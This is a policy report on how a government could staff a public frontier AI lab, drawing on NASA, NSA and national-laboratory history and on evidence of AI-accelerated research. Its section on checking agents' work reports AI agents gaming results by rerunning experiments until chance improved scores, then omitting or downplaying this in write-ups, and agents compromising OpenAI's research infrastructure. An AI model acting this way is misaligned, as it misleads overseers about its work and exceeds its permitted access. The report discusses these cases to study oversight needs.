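A government could copy this by training about 50 experts to direct an AI lab that a university or company operates. It would then depend less on any one operator, but the operator would still need several hundred people who could train models. The government would also have to work harder than it usually does to recruit and keep its own staff. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories was having trouble doing both and was not fully addressing the problem.

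### NASA's engineers lost practice as contractors took over

NASA opened in October 1958 by absorbing the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body with about 8,000 employees. NACA engineers had spent their careers running wind tunnels and test flights, and about 45 of them formed the first group to work on sending people into space. In 1960 the agency also took over from the army several thousand rocket specialists led by the German engineer Wernher von Braun. NASA began with far more expertise than Livermore or Naval Reactors did.

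Apollo, the programme to land people on the Moon, was still much too big for NASA's own staff. In the mid-1960s NASA had about 36,000 employees, while roughly ten times as many people worked on its projects at companies and universities. Contractors received about 90% of the money.

The in-house engineers decided how the parts of the system would fit together, wrote the requirements, tested what the contractors delivered and controlled the flights. Some also kept building hardware. Von Braun's centre in Alabama assembled the lowest stage of the first two Saturn V Moon rockets before Boeing took over production. Engineers who had built these stages were well placed to judge whether Boeing's were sound.

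NASA's budget fell before the last Moon landing, and by the mid-1970s the agency had only about 25,000 employees. Its engineers spent more time supervising contractors and less time building. In 1996 NASA handed most of the space shuttle's daily operations to a single company. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew, investigators said staff cuts and reliance on contractors had weakened NASA's own safety checks.

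A few years later a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined NASA's workforce. It concluded that the staff lacked skill and experience because industry had done most of the hardware development for the previous one to two decades. The committee saw this as the real problem, rather than the staff's age or numbers, which people often worried about. More than a third of the staff were between 35 and 45, an age at which many engineers in industry would already have worked on several new vehicles.

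NASA lets its older engineers retire in phases and spend a quarter of their remaining time mentoring younger colleagues, according to HRD's *Forget the rockets. NASA’s real achievement is its ‘lifers’*. Mentoring helps, but the younger engineers also have to design rockets themselves to become good at it.

The agency's best-known exception is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which built the large Mars rovers. The California Institute of Technology runs the laboratory as an FFRDC, so its staff are not civil servants, but they have kept designing and building spacecraft themselves. This suggests that whether people keep doing the difficult work matters more than who employs them.

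The Department of Energy may be repeating NASA's mistake with Genesis-Science-1, because Arcee does all the training while government-funded scientists provide data and test the results. If later models are built the same way, those scientists will become very good at testing models but still have no experience training one. A government that wanted its own lab later could ask Arcee to include some government staff on the training team now.

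### The NSA taught a secret subject

For much of its history, the NSA could hardly hire experienced codebreakers, because few people outside the government practised modern codebreaking. It instead recruited able mathematicians and taught them to break codes.

The agency's best-known summer programme for undergraduates takes about two dozen leading mathematics students a year. They apply the previous autumn to allow time for security checks, then spend 12 weeks on real problems, many of them classified. New full-time mathematicians have typically entered a three-year programme that combines classes with postings of several months each in different offices. By the end, recruits have found out which work they enjoy and shown the agency what they are good at.

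The NSA found other ways to use mathematicians who preferred to stay at universities. Since the 1950s, professors with clearances have spent summers working together on its problems. Others have come for a sabbatical of a year or so, and the agency has paid for unclassified research at universities. It also has a dedicated FFRDC, run by the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses. The first of the FFRDC's three centres opened in Princeton at the end of the 1950s. Mathematicians at these centres do secret work for the agency in a setting much more like a university department than a government office.

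This combination produced experts who were well ahead of the rest of the world. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher that became a national standard discovered a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They learned that the NSA already knew about it and agreed to keep it secret. Academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990. So a government body can lead a technical field for many years with staff it has trained itself.

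Keeping experts has become harder. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the NSA was losing 5.6% of its scientists, engineers and mathematicians a year, and 8% or 9% of its hackers and the staff of its round-the-clock operations centre. The newspaper treated this as a crisis, though many companies lose staff faster. If these rates held, half of a group would have left after 12 years at 5.6%, and after just over seven years at 9%.

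The agency kept people partly because few other places could use what they knew. That began to change when investors discovered that codebreakers were good at finding patterns in prices. Jim Simons, who had worked at the Princeton centre in the 1960s, founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies and hired several mathematicians with a background in codes. Later, technology companies also wanted cybersecurity experts.

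A public AI lab would compete with AI companies for staff from its first day. Anyone it taught to train a frontier model could leave for Anthropic or Google and probably earn several times as much. The lab could still copy the NSA's summer programmes and its arrangements for professors, which would bring in good people for short periods even if few of them wanted a career there.

### How do the national laboratories recruit now?

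The Department of Energy's laboratories find many of their future staff through internships. The main programme for undergraduates lasts ten weeks in the summer or 16 weeks during a term. People with doctorates often start in two- or three-year research posts (postdocs), and the laboratories offer some of them permanent jobs.

The Federation of American Scientists interviewed current and former staff at seven of the laboratories about recruitment. Many described the laboratories as a compromise between government and industry, with better pay than the civil service and more security than a company. But many students did not know the jobs existed, and recruiters lacked the money to search for specialists in fields such as AI. High housing costs or a remote site put some candidates off. The laboratories had also weakened their pensions over the previous decade, which removed one reason to stay.

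Some laboratories let staff take leave to start or join a company and return later. These laboratories praise the arrangement because returning staff bring commercial experience. AI researchers who took such leave could easily stay away for good, though a few returning from a frontier company would be very useful.

There seem to be no public figures on how many computing staff the laboratories lose to AI companies. Some do move into the industry. Glenn Lockwood, for example, a supercomputing specialist, left the Department of Energy's computing centre at Berkeley and later worked for Microsoft. In his working notes, he doubts that government can catch up in AI, because companies build larger data centres and paying customers push them harder than public researchers would. Budget swings also drive people away.

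Lockwood advises planning for constant staff turnover. The laboratories already do this when they buy a new supercomputer, hiring postdocs to rewrite scientific programs for it and expecting many of them to move to industry afterwards. For people a laboratory hopes to keep, Lockwood recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments, but doubts that work-life balance attracts the most motivated people, since they will work too much wherever they are. The staff who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists listed it among the laboratories' advantages. Both could be right, since the federation asked about laboratory staff in general and Lockwood has in mind people whom AI companies would also like to hire.

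The effect of turnover is easy to estimate for the illustrative lab's 300 core researchers and engineers:

| Share who leave each year | New recruits needed each year | Time until half of a starting group has left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (NSA scientists, 2018) | 17 | 12 years |
| 9% (NSA hackers, upper figure) | 27 | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 60 | 3.1 years |
| 33% | 100 | 1.7 years |

If a recruit takes a year to become useful and a third of the staff leaves every year, about 100 of the 300 would always be learning. At $400,000 each, they would cost $40 million a year, which is small beside a computing bill of $1.75 billion. A rich government could therefore afford very high turnover among most of its researchers.

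The lab could not give everyone short appointments. If ten of the 30 people who plan its frontier runs left every year, it would have to keep hiring from the very few people in the world who can do that work. Those who stayed would also spend much of their time explaining earlier decisions to new colleagues. The sensible version of Lockwood's plan would give short appointments to perhaps 270 people and spend whatever it took to keep the other 30.

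High turnover has one advantage for the lab. If it became known as the best place to learn how to train a frontier model, strong graduates might accept a lower salary for two or three years because of what they could earn afterwards. The lab would be paying to train future employees of the AI companies, which the government might reasonably decide was good for the country. Former staff might also be willing to return later in their careers.

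### Why did these institutions succeed?

All four drew on existing expertise rather than starting with inexperienced people alone. Livermore's novices could study the results from Los Alamos, and Rickover's group learned from the scientists at Oak Ridge. NASA had the NACA and von Braun's team, while the NSA inherited codebreakers from the Second World War. A public AI lab would have to recruit its first experts from existing companies, including smaller ones, because no public body has the experience it needs.

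The experts also had to keep practising, and a weapons factory at Oak Ridge shows what can happen when they stop. Until the late 1980s the factory made a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When the government needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone and the records were poor. A new team rebuilt the process, but the material did not work properly. The team eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity that had been in the original ingredients. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, and modern cleaning methods removed it.

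Fogbank is an extreme case of tacit knowledge, because even the people who had the knowledge didn't know they had it. AI labs probably have similar knowledge, such as a setting that stabilises training for reasons nobody has investigated. A lab that trained one large model and then waited five years for the money to train another could lose this knowledge without noticing.

Livermore and Los Alamos face a milder version of the problem. According to the National Academies, they have not fully competed to design a weapon since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The laboratories have kept their designers busy with computer simulations and reviews of each other's work. Few people can say how well those designers would do if they had to produce an entirely new weapon.

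Competition between the weapons laboratories helped in the earlier years. Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, describes the glee of Los Alamos scientists when Livermore's first tests failed, and quotes Teller's later view that the laboratories needed each other to stay honest. A public AI lab would have plenty of competitors, which is healthier than having none, but its experts could leave government to join them. A nuclear weapons designer who was tired of Livermore could realistically go only to Los Alamos, so the government kept that person's skills either way.

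All four institutions did work that was rare or forbidden elsewhere, which is the main reason to doubt that an AI lab could keep its people as well as they did. Private demand for such skills still caused some trouble. The civilian nuclear industry was already making attractive offers to trained officers, so Rickover's interviewers looked hard for commitment to the navy. An AI lab's best defence would be to offer work that companies can't, such as research with classified data or the freedom to publish everything.

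### Which laboratories are missing from this history?

These institutions are famous because they lasted, so they are a biased sample. If institutions that failed also had stable funding and careful training, those two things would explain little about why others succeeded. Insiders also wrote much of the record. Livermore and its own historian published most of the accounts of its early years, and former staff wrote two of the main descriptions of Naval Reactors.

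Even Los Alamos nearly lost its expertise after World War II, when many of its scientists went back to universities. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* describes how a shortage of staff then delayed work on the hydrogen bomb. The laboratory recovered because the Cold War gave the government a reason to keep funding it.

The Institute for Numerical Analysis was less fortunate. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal research agency, set it up on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1947 to study how to solve mathematical problems with the new electronic computers. By 1950 its staff had built one of the fastest computers in the world. In 1952, researchers there helped invent the conjugate gradient method, which scientists still use to solve very large systems of equations.

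The institute had excellent people, a leading computer and an important subject, roughly what supporters of a public AI lab hope to assemble. But it depended heavily on Defense Department money, and it closed in 1954 when that funding ended. UCLA took over the computer and some of the staff, while others left for companies and other universities. George Forsythe, one of the institute's mathematicians, later founded Stanford's computer science department, which has trained many of the people who now work for AI companies.

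## Does AI that does AI research reduce the number of experts needed?

A public lab could recruit and keep its experts more easily if it needed fewer of them. The leading companies now hand much of their research to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. If agents could do most of the work of the illustrative lab's 300 core researchers and engineers, a government might need to find only a few dozen people.

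### How much of the work does AI already do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

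Staff gave a lower estimate of their own gains. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately (METR 2026).

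According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent work to each day of a researcher's work counts only how long the agents run, and an agent can run all day without achieving anything. OpenAI also says it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

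The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

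The estimate falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but a private version of the same report said that it plausibly had (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

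### Which jobs still need experienced people?

Agents do best when a task has a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

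They are also good at finding out why something has broken. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. One team at OpenAI has stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers now come. But crashes are easy to notice, and it is harder to tell why a run that seems healthy is learning less than it should. Experienced people probably still do most of this diagnosis.

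Anthropic tested its models' research judgement by taking 129 moments at which its researchers had made a wrong turn and having the models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. A model that improves on poor decisions but rarely on good ones would help capable newcomers more than experts, which is encouraging for a public lab because it would have many newcomers.

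The evidence on inventing new methods is mixed. Anthropic asked AI agents to solve a safety problem, getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker supervisor. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

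*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents did much worse. Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a post-training technique, then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique did better than Fable's, but after Epoch AI adjusted for how much it slowed training, it achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement. The test covered only one problem, and the result may already be out of date because both models' developers have since released stronger models.

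Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier lab into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works alone. Applied to the lab's main specialisms, the same scale gives roughly these levels:

| Specialism | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code run faster | 4 | Claude far outperforms a skilled person who has a working day |
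| Writing research and infrastructure code | 4 | Claude writes most of it at Anthropic, and people direct and review |
| Keeping the chips and training runs going | 3–4 | Agents find the causes of crashes quickly |
| Preparing data and building practice environments | 3 | Agents write the code, and people decide what counts as a good answer |
| Running and analysing experiments | 3 | Agents are fast but sometimes exaggerate their results |
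| Inventing training methods | 2 | One striking success and one clear failure |
| Planning a full-size run | 1–2 | High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce |

These ratings are rough, but METR's assessment supports their order. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the lower ratings may not last.

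### How small could the core staff be?

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the lab's work *k* times as fast. To do the same work as before, the lab would need:

300 × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) people

If half the work is coding and AI makes it eight times as fast, the lab needs 169 people. The other half takes as long as ever, so even infinitely fast coding would only reduce the staff to 150. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is more optimistic, and calculates from standard economic models that eight times as much code makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

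A core staff of 300 could be cut to 100 if AI made 76% of the work eight times as fast. Even if AI sped up all of the work this much, the lab would still need 38 people, so 30 would not be enough. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, which is the same ratio as going from 300 to 30. But Anthropic sells the tools that are supposed to make this possible, and it has kept hiring quickly.

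The table below compares the original lab with versions that have 100 and 30 core staff. Each version keeps the 30 people who can plan a frontier run, on the assumption that planning is the last job AI takes over. Pay and clearance rates are the same as in the earlier calculations, and the clearance row assumes the lab hires only citizens and wants its whole core staff cleared after a year. The last row assumes the smaller labs use as many agents in total as a 300-person lab with OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to one.

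| | 300 core staff | 100 core staff | 30 core staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can plan a frontier run | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Others with some frontier experience | 135 | 50 | 0 |
| Capable newcomers | 135 | 20 | 0 |
| Annual payroll | $202 million | $97 million | $54 million |
| Citizens to recruit | 461 | 154 | 46 |
| Replacements each year if 20% leave | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Agents' work per person per day | 3.1 days | 9.3 days | 31 days |

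Individual salaries matter more as total payroll shrinks. The 100-person lab could pay its planners $5 million each and still have a smaller payroll than the original lab, but those salaries would be just as hard to defend politically.

The cost of agents would use up the savings on salaries. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the company's public prices, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, agents would cost $45 million for 300 people at the lower rate and $175 million for 100 people at the higher rate. The 100-person lab would save $105 million on salaries but spend an extra $130 million on agents. If it bought them from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would be paying those companies money that would otherwise have gone to its own staff.

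Clearances become much less of a problem for most of the staff, but all three labs still have to recruit the same 46 citizens who can plan a frontier run. Agents replace the engineers and newcomers, whom the lab could have found anyway, before they replace the people who are hard to find.

At first, the smallest lab would spend almost no time on training because it has no newcomers, whereas the original lab would have to wait perhaps a year for its 135 newcomers to become useful. But if a fifth of the planners left each year, the smallest lab would have to hire six replacements from outside because it would have nobody to promote. Like Naval Reactors and the NSA, a public AI lab would be wise to keep some junior people learning the work, even when AI agents could do their jobs more cheaply.

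Cutting staff also assumes that the frontier stays where it is. The companies have agents at least as good, and they have mostly used them to work faster. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast, a public lab that uses agents to halve its staff will work at Anthropic's old speed and fall further behind. A small staff makes more sense for a government that can accept a model several months old. It would also make sense if computing power came to limit progress more than people do, which would favour a rich government. Anthropic expects this to happen if AI systems learn to build their successors.

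### Who would check the agents' work?

The remaining staff would need to be very good, because agents can make a failed experiment look like a success. In the Epoch AI test, both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left it out. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result. A newcomer at a government lab might believe such write-ups and put a useless method into the lab's next model.

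People are already finding it hard to keep up with AI's work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so it now has Claude check every proposed change first. This is a useful safeguard, but when the company tried it on old code, Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A planner in the 30-person lab would receive 31 days of agents' work every day and could look closely at only a small sample.

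Agents can also damage the lab that runs them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A public lab that ran agents on a classified network would need its own experts with clearances to watch them.

Each person in a 30-person lab would also have to cover several specialisms. If the only one who understood numerical errors left, the others might not recognise the next numerical error.

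### What if 15 executives could run a frontier company?

jhallard argues that automation will make AI companies easier for a government to control. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce because they can leave. jhallard expects AI to replace support and finance staff first and software engineers next, and perhaps the core researchers after that. Power would move towards the top, until perhaps 15 executives were overseeing a largely automated process.

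Governments have a lot of practice at dealing with executives. They can demand board seats, replace the chief executive or threaten people with personal liability. A company that had automated its AI research would resemble an ordinary defence contractor. jhallard thinks a government might just wait for that to happen, which the essay calls "nationalization by patience". But jhallard isn't sure it will happen, because the judgement of the last 50 employees may prove impossible to automate, in which case they would keep their power indefinitely.

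jhallard's executives are in charge of a process that already works. A government could surely find 15 equally capable managers, as the University of California and MIT have done for public laboratories since the 1940s, but in a new lab they would first have to create that process, which takes the kind of researchers the government lacks. The argument therefore makes a better case for taking over an existing company later than for building a public lab now.

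Automation could also change who holds the know-how, which is now mostly in researchers' heads. If agents did most of the research, more of it would be in things the AI company owns: its internal models, the agents' instructions and the records of what the agents had tried. A public lab could hire 30 of Anthropic's best people and find them much less productive without Anthropic's agents.

Anthropic already treats this knowledge as valuable. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which would include a public lab.

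### Would the lab depend on the companies' models instead?

The strongest research agents run on models owned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could widen a leading company's advantage. A public lab could match the budget, but it could not get new models as early unless a company agreed, and that company could keep its best models to itself or cut the lab off later.

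Security concerns could also restrict access. In August, OpenAI limited its Astra model to higher-security research environments, even for its own staff, after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. A lab on a heavily guarded government site might meet such conditions more easily than most customers, but the company would still set them.

Once the lab has downloaded an open-weight model, it can run the model on its own chips inside a classified network, and nobody can withdraw it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the leading public models in early December 2026, so it was roughly as good as they were in early June. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May. On that comparison, Ergo could do much of a government lab's coding.

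That is probably too optimistic. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview before its release, and open models are further behind on tests whose questions are unpublished. On those tests Ergo could be nearly a year behind, which would make it about as good as the leading models were at the end of 2025. OpenAI says that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. So an American open-weight model might do most of the lab's coding, or it might be little more than a helpful assistant. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, but a government is unlikely to want a Chinese model writing software for a secret lab.

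The lab could improve an open-weight model by training it on the lab's own code and records of its experiments. Once it had built a good model, it could use that for research and rely less on other developers' models. Until then, it could use commercial models for unclassified work and keep an open-weight model ready in case it lost access to them. It could estimate how much losing access would set back its research by having one team work without commercial models for a month.

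## Which staffing arrangements avoid an AI company as operator, and how long would each take?

A public lab needs an organisation to employ its staff. A university or existing nonprofit could employ them, or the government could fund a new nonprofit built around a team of recruits. The government could also borrow people from other employers, buy a smaller AI company, or take over a leading one and turn it into a public body.

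The times below are rough estimates, counted from the day Congress passes a law that authorises and funds the lab.

| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | First 50 senior people | Legal steps | Time to a working team | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or existing nonprofit runs a new FFRDC | The university or nonprofit | Its own researchers and recruits from AI companies | Public notices, White House review, choice of operator | 21 months | Slow to set up |
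| New nonprofit | The nonprofit | Founders who leave AI companies, and people they know | Incorporation, funding agreement | 10 months | Depends on a few founders |
| Secondments and reserves | Mostly their usual employers | Universities, nonprofits and other laboratories | A separate agreement or appointment for each person | 3–6 months per person, but no complete team | People are temporary or part-time |
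| Smaller AI company | The public body or nonprofit that buys it | The company's staff | Permission to buy, then a negotiated sale | 12 months | Has not built a frontier model |
| Nationalised incumbent | The government or a contractor | The incumbent's staff | Transfer of ownership, probably lawsuits | 12 months if the staff stay | The best people may leave |

### A university or existing nonprofit

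The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a National AI Laboratory, which the Department of Commerce would sponsor as an FFRDC. Its staff would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, help write international standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls. They would mostly experiment on models that others had trained, because training a competitive one from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A first version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

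That laboratory would have little need for the 30 people who can plan a frontier training run. It might train small models for its experiments, which would give its staff some practice. A government that wanted a frontier model would need a far larger budget and different recruits, but it could follow the same legal steps.

To create an FFRDC, a department must show that existing organisations can't meet its need, that it can fund the centre steadily and that the operator will be free of conflicts of interest. It publishes at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement office reviews the plan. The department then chooses an operator and signs an agreement that can last up to five years before renewal.

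The department must also have enough experts of its own to judge the work. The federation suggests that CAISI could do this for its proposed laboratory, which makes sense because the laboratory would test models, as CAISI already does. Judging whether a training run is going well takes different experience, so the sponsor of a frontier lab would probably have to hire a few people who had managed such runs, much as Naval Reactors keeps engineers to direct its contractors.

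The federation estimates that a new FFRDC takes roughly 12 to 18 months from first notice to full operation. It gives two examples, both run by the nonprofit MITRE. The Department of Homeland Security announced its plan for one centre in April 2008 and chose MITRE in 2009. The first notice for the other, a cybersecurity centre that Commerce sponsors, appeared on 22 April 2013, and MITRE won the contract 17 months later, on 24 September 2014.

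A frontier lab would probably take longer to set up. In the cybersecurity case, the 17 months ended with the contract, and MITRE still had to assemble a team, though it could move people from other centres it already ran. A university that had never trained a frontier model would only be starting to recruit its most important staff when it got the contract.

A department could save most of a year by adding a frontier lab to a national laboratory it already sponsors. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley both have large AI programmes, and their operators already have contracts and payrolls. But the new lab would inherit the old one's habits. The federation notes complaints that closer oversight by the Department of Energy has made the department's laboratories less flexible. A training team that had to ask permission for every change of plan would find it very hard to keep up with Anthropic or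 Google.

### A new nonprofit

xAI and Anthropic both began with small groups of researchers who had left other AI companies, and a nonprofit could begin the same way. The European Future AI Lab is trying something similar. It expects to start work between four and seven months after its announcement, though it had backers and computing time arranged beforehand.

Incorporating a nonprofit takes only weeks, but getting public money to it takes longer. The fastest route may be an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. According to Mahmood, the Pentagon now uses these agreements by default to acquire AI tools, but many civilian agencies lack the authority to use them. A nonprofit could start under such an agreement while its sponsor worked through the FFRDC process.

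Most of the first 50 people would come through the founders' contacts, as the early physicists did at the Rad Lab. Hiring this way is quick and brings in people who have worked together before, but a quarrel among the founders could wreck the lab. If the government owned the site and the chips, as it does at Los Alamos, it could at least bring in another operator without starting again.

### Could secondments or a reserve supply the staff?

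A secondment is a temporary posting in which someone works for one organisation while another still employs them. In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI studied how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights. It identified three promising routes:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, nonprofit or FFRDC can lend someone to an agency for two years, and then for up to two more. The lender can go on paying the person's salary. For-profit companies can't take part, which rules out Google and Anthropic.
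- An agency can appoint someone from any employer as an expert or consultant. The appointee can't do the work of regular employees, and in 2025 could earn no more than about $163,000.
- Under exceptions known as Schedule A, an agency can hire without the usual competition for a wider range of work, at ordinary federal pay.

Hiring by these routes commonly takes three to six months, which is too slow for an emergency but acceptable for a new lab. But the lab needs people who will stay, and a university can end a secondment at any time. It is most likely to want its AI experts back when other employers want them too. Someone on a secondment can lead a federal project but can't supervise federal employees, so they couldn't be research director of a government-operated lab.

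These rules cover postings to federal agencies. The operator of a GOCO lab could make its own agreements with universities, or even with companies. Ten professors on two-year secondments could design experiments and teach newcomers if permanent staff ran the cluster.

Tech Force gives some idea of how fast the government can bring in less experienced people. OPM launched it in December 2025 to place early-career technologists in agencies for two years, and wanted 1,000 in the first group. By May 2026 it had hired about 200, but only ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials have complained about lengthy onboarding and veterans' preference rules.

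Between June and November, nearly 90 people a month started work through Tech Force. At that rate, a government-operated lab could fill its 135 places for capable newcomers in under two months, if it could persuade enough recruits to choose it over other agencies. Tech Force's first six months are a better guide to how long a new programme takes to get started.

OPM now plans versions of Tech Force for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The Pentagon already has one called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Its recruits are young and serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). That is short for a frontier lab, because many of the first recruits would leave around the time of the first full training run or just after it.

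Trump has also suggested creating an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026). But the Space Force began with thousands of people from the Air Force who already operated satellites, and no part of the government has a similar group who train frontier models.

The AI National Security Strategic Reserve is meant to reach more experienced people. In the memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" this pool of outside experts. On 1 December, OPM accidentally published a draft recruitment website and quickly took it down, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which summarises a report in The Washington Sun. Six months after the memorandum, the reserve had apparently not begun recruiting openly.

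The draft described volunteers who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances and could not advise on matters involving their own employers. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and predicts that clearance delays will be a problem.

Reservists would probably be special government employees, who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year. With a working year of 250 days, a lab would need about 58 of them to fill 30 full-time posts. They would move between the public lab and its competitors, and nearly every decision at the lab would affect those competitors. The reserve could still supply outside reviewers. Before an expensive run, for example, five reservists could spend a week looking for mistakes in the plan.

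### Buying a smaller AI company

Unlike a group of new recruits, the staff of a company like Arcee have already trained large models together, and the company owns their code, data and records of failed experiments. Buying the company would bring all of this into the public lab. Hiring only the team would be cheaper but would leave most of it behind.

Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency can't buy a company and run it as part of the government unless Congress specifically authorises it. It might be simpler for the nonprofit that runs the lab to buy the company with money from its sponsor, if the funding agreement allowed it.

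jhallard's essay considers a related strategy, in which the government picks a company that is willing to help but behind the frontier and tries to improve its capabilities. Money and chips are the easiest things to give it. The company can use new chips quickly, but it may struggle to adopt another company's training methods if they depend on a different model design. jhallard also worries that the company would slow down once it no longer had to compete for customers.

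Another difficulty is that a small company is expensive by the time it has proved it can do the job. Moonshot's valuation reached about $45 billion in 2026, after it had built a model close to the frontier. A government that buys earlier would pay less, but the team might never build such a model. The government could limit how much it risks by paying part of the price only if key staff stay for three or four years, as commercial buyers often do.

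### Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should be ready to take over both companies. They doubt that either will ever make enough money to satisfy investors, because a frontier model loses much of its value within months, competing models perform similarly, and Chinese developers give away models that are nearly as good. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders would turn the research sides into something like national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities.

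Staff would receive civil-service pay, and anyone unhappy with that "can go elsewhere". jhallard's essay suggests that the most valuable people would leave. In its scenario, the government forces a successful company to change a model, and the job takes twice as long as usual because staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. After the first senior researchers resign, investors get scared, the government guarantees the company's debts in return for seats on the board, and people who joined for the money leave too. The government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

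Schneier and Sanders describe a different situation, in which the company has already failed and nobody is forcing it to act against its principles. Its shares would be worth little, so a research scientist would compare the federal pay cap of $197,200 with a salary of about $360,000, not with a package of well over $1 million. Some would stay, especially if they liked the idea of working for the public. But Google can pay researchers out of its advertising revenue, so the best would probably still have good offers.

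The lab could survive heavy losses if enough of the people who can plan a frontier run stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic together might have 2,450 model-builders. If 80% left, 490 would remain, which is more than the illustrative lab's whole core staff. But if only 100 of the 2,450 could plan a frontier run, at least 30 of those would have to stay. Those 100 would also find other jobs most easily, and jhallard says a surprising number of core researchers are already rich enough to put the mission first.

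Civil-service pay is the weakest part of the proposal, but it isn't essential, because a nationalised lab with a nonprofit operator could pay staff up to $695,000 without a special exception.

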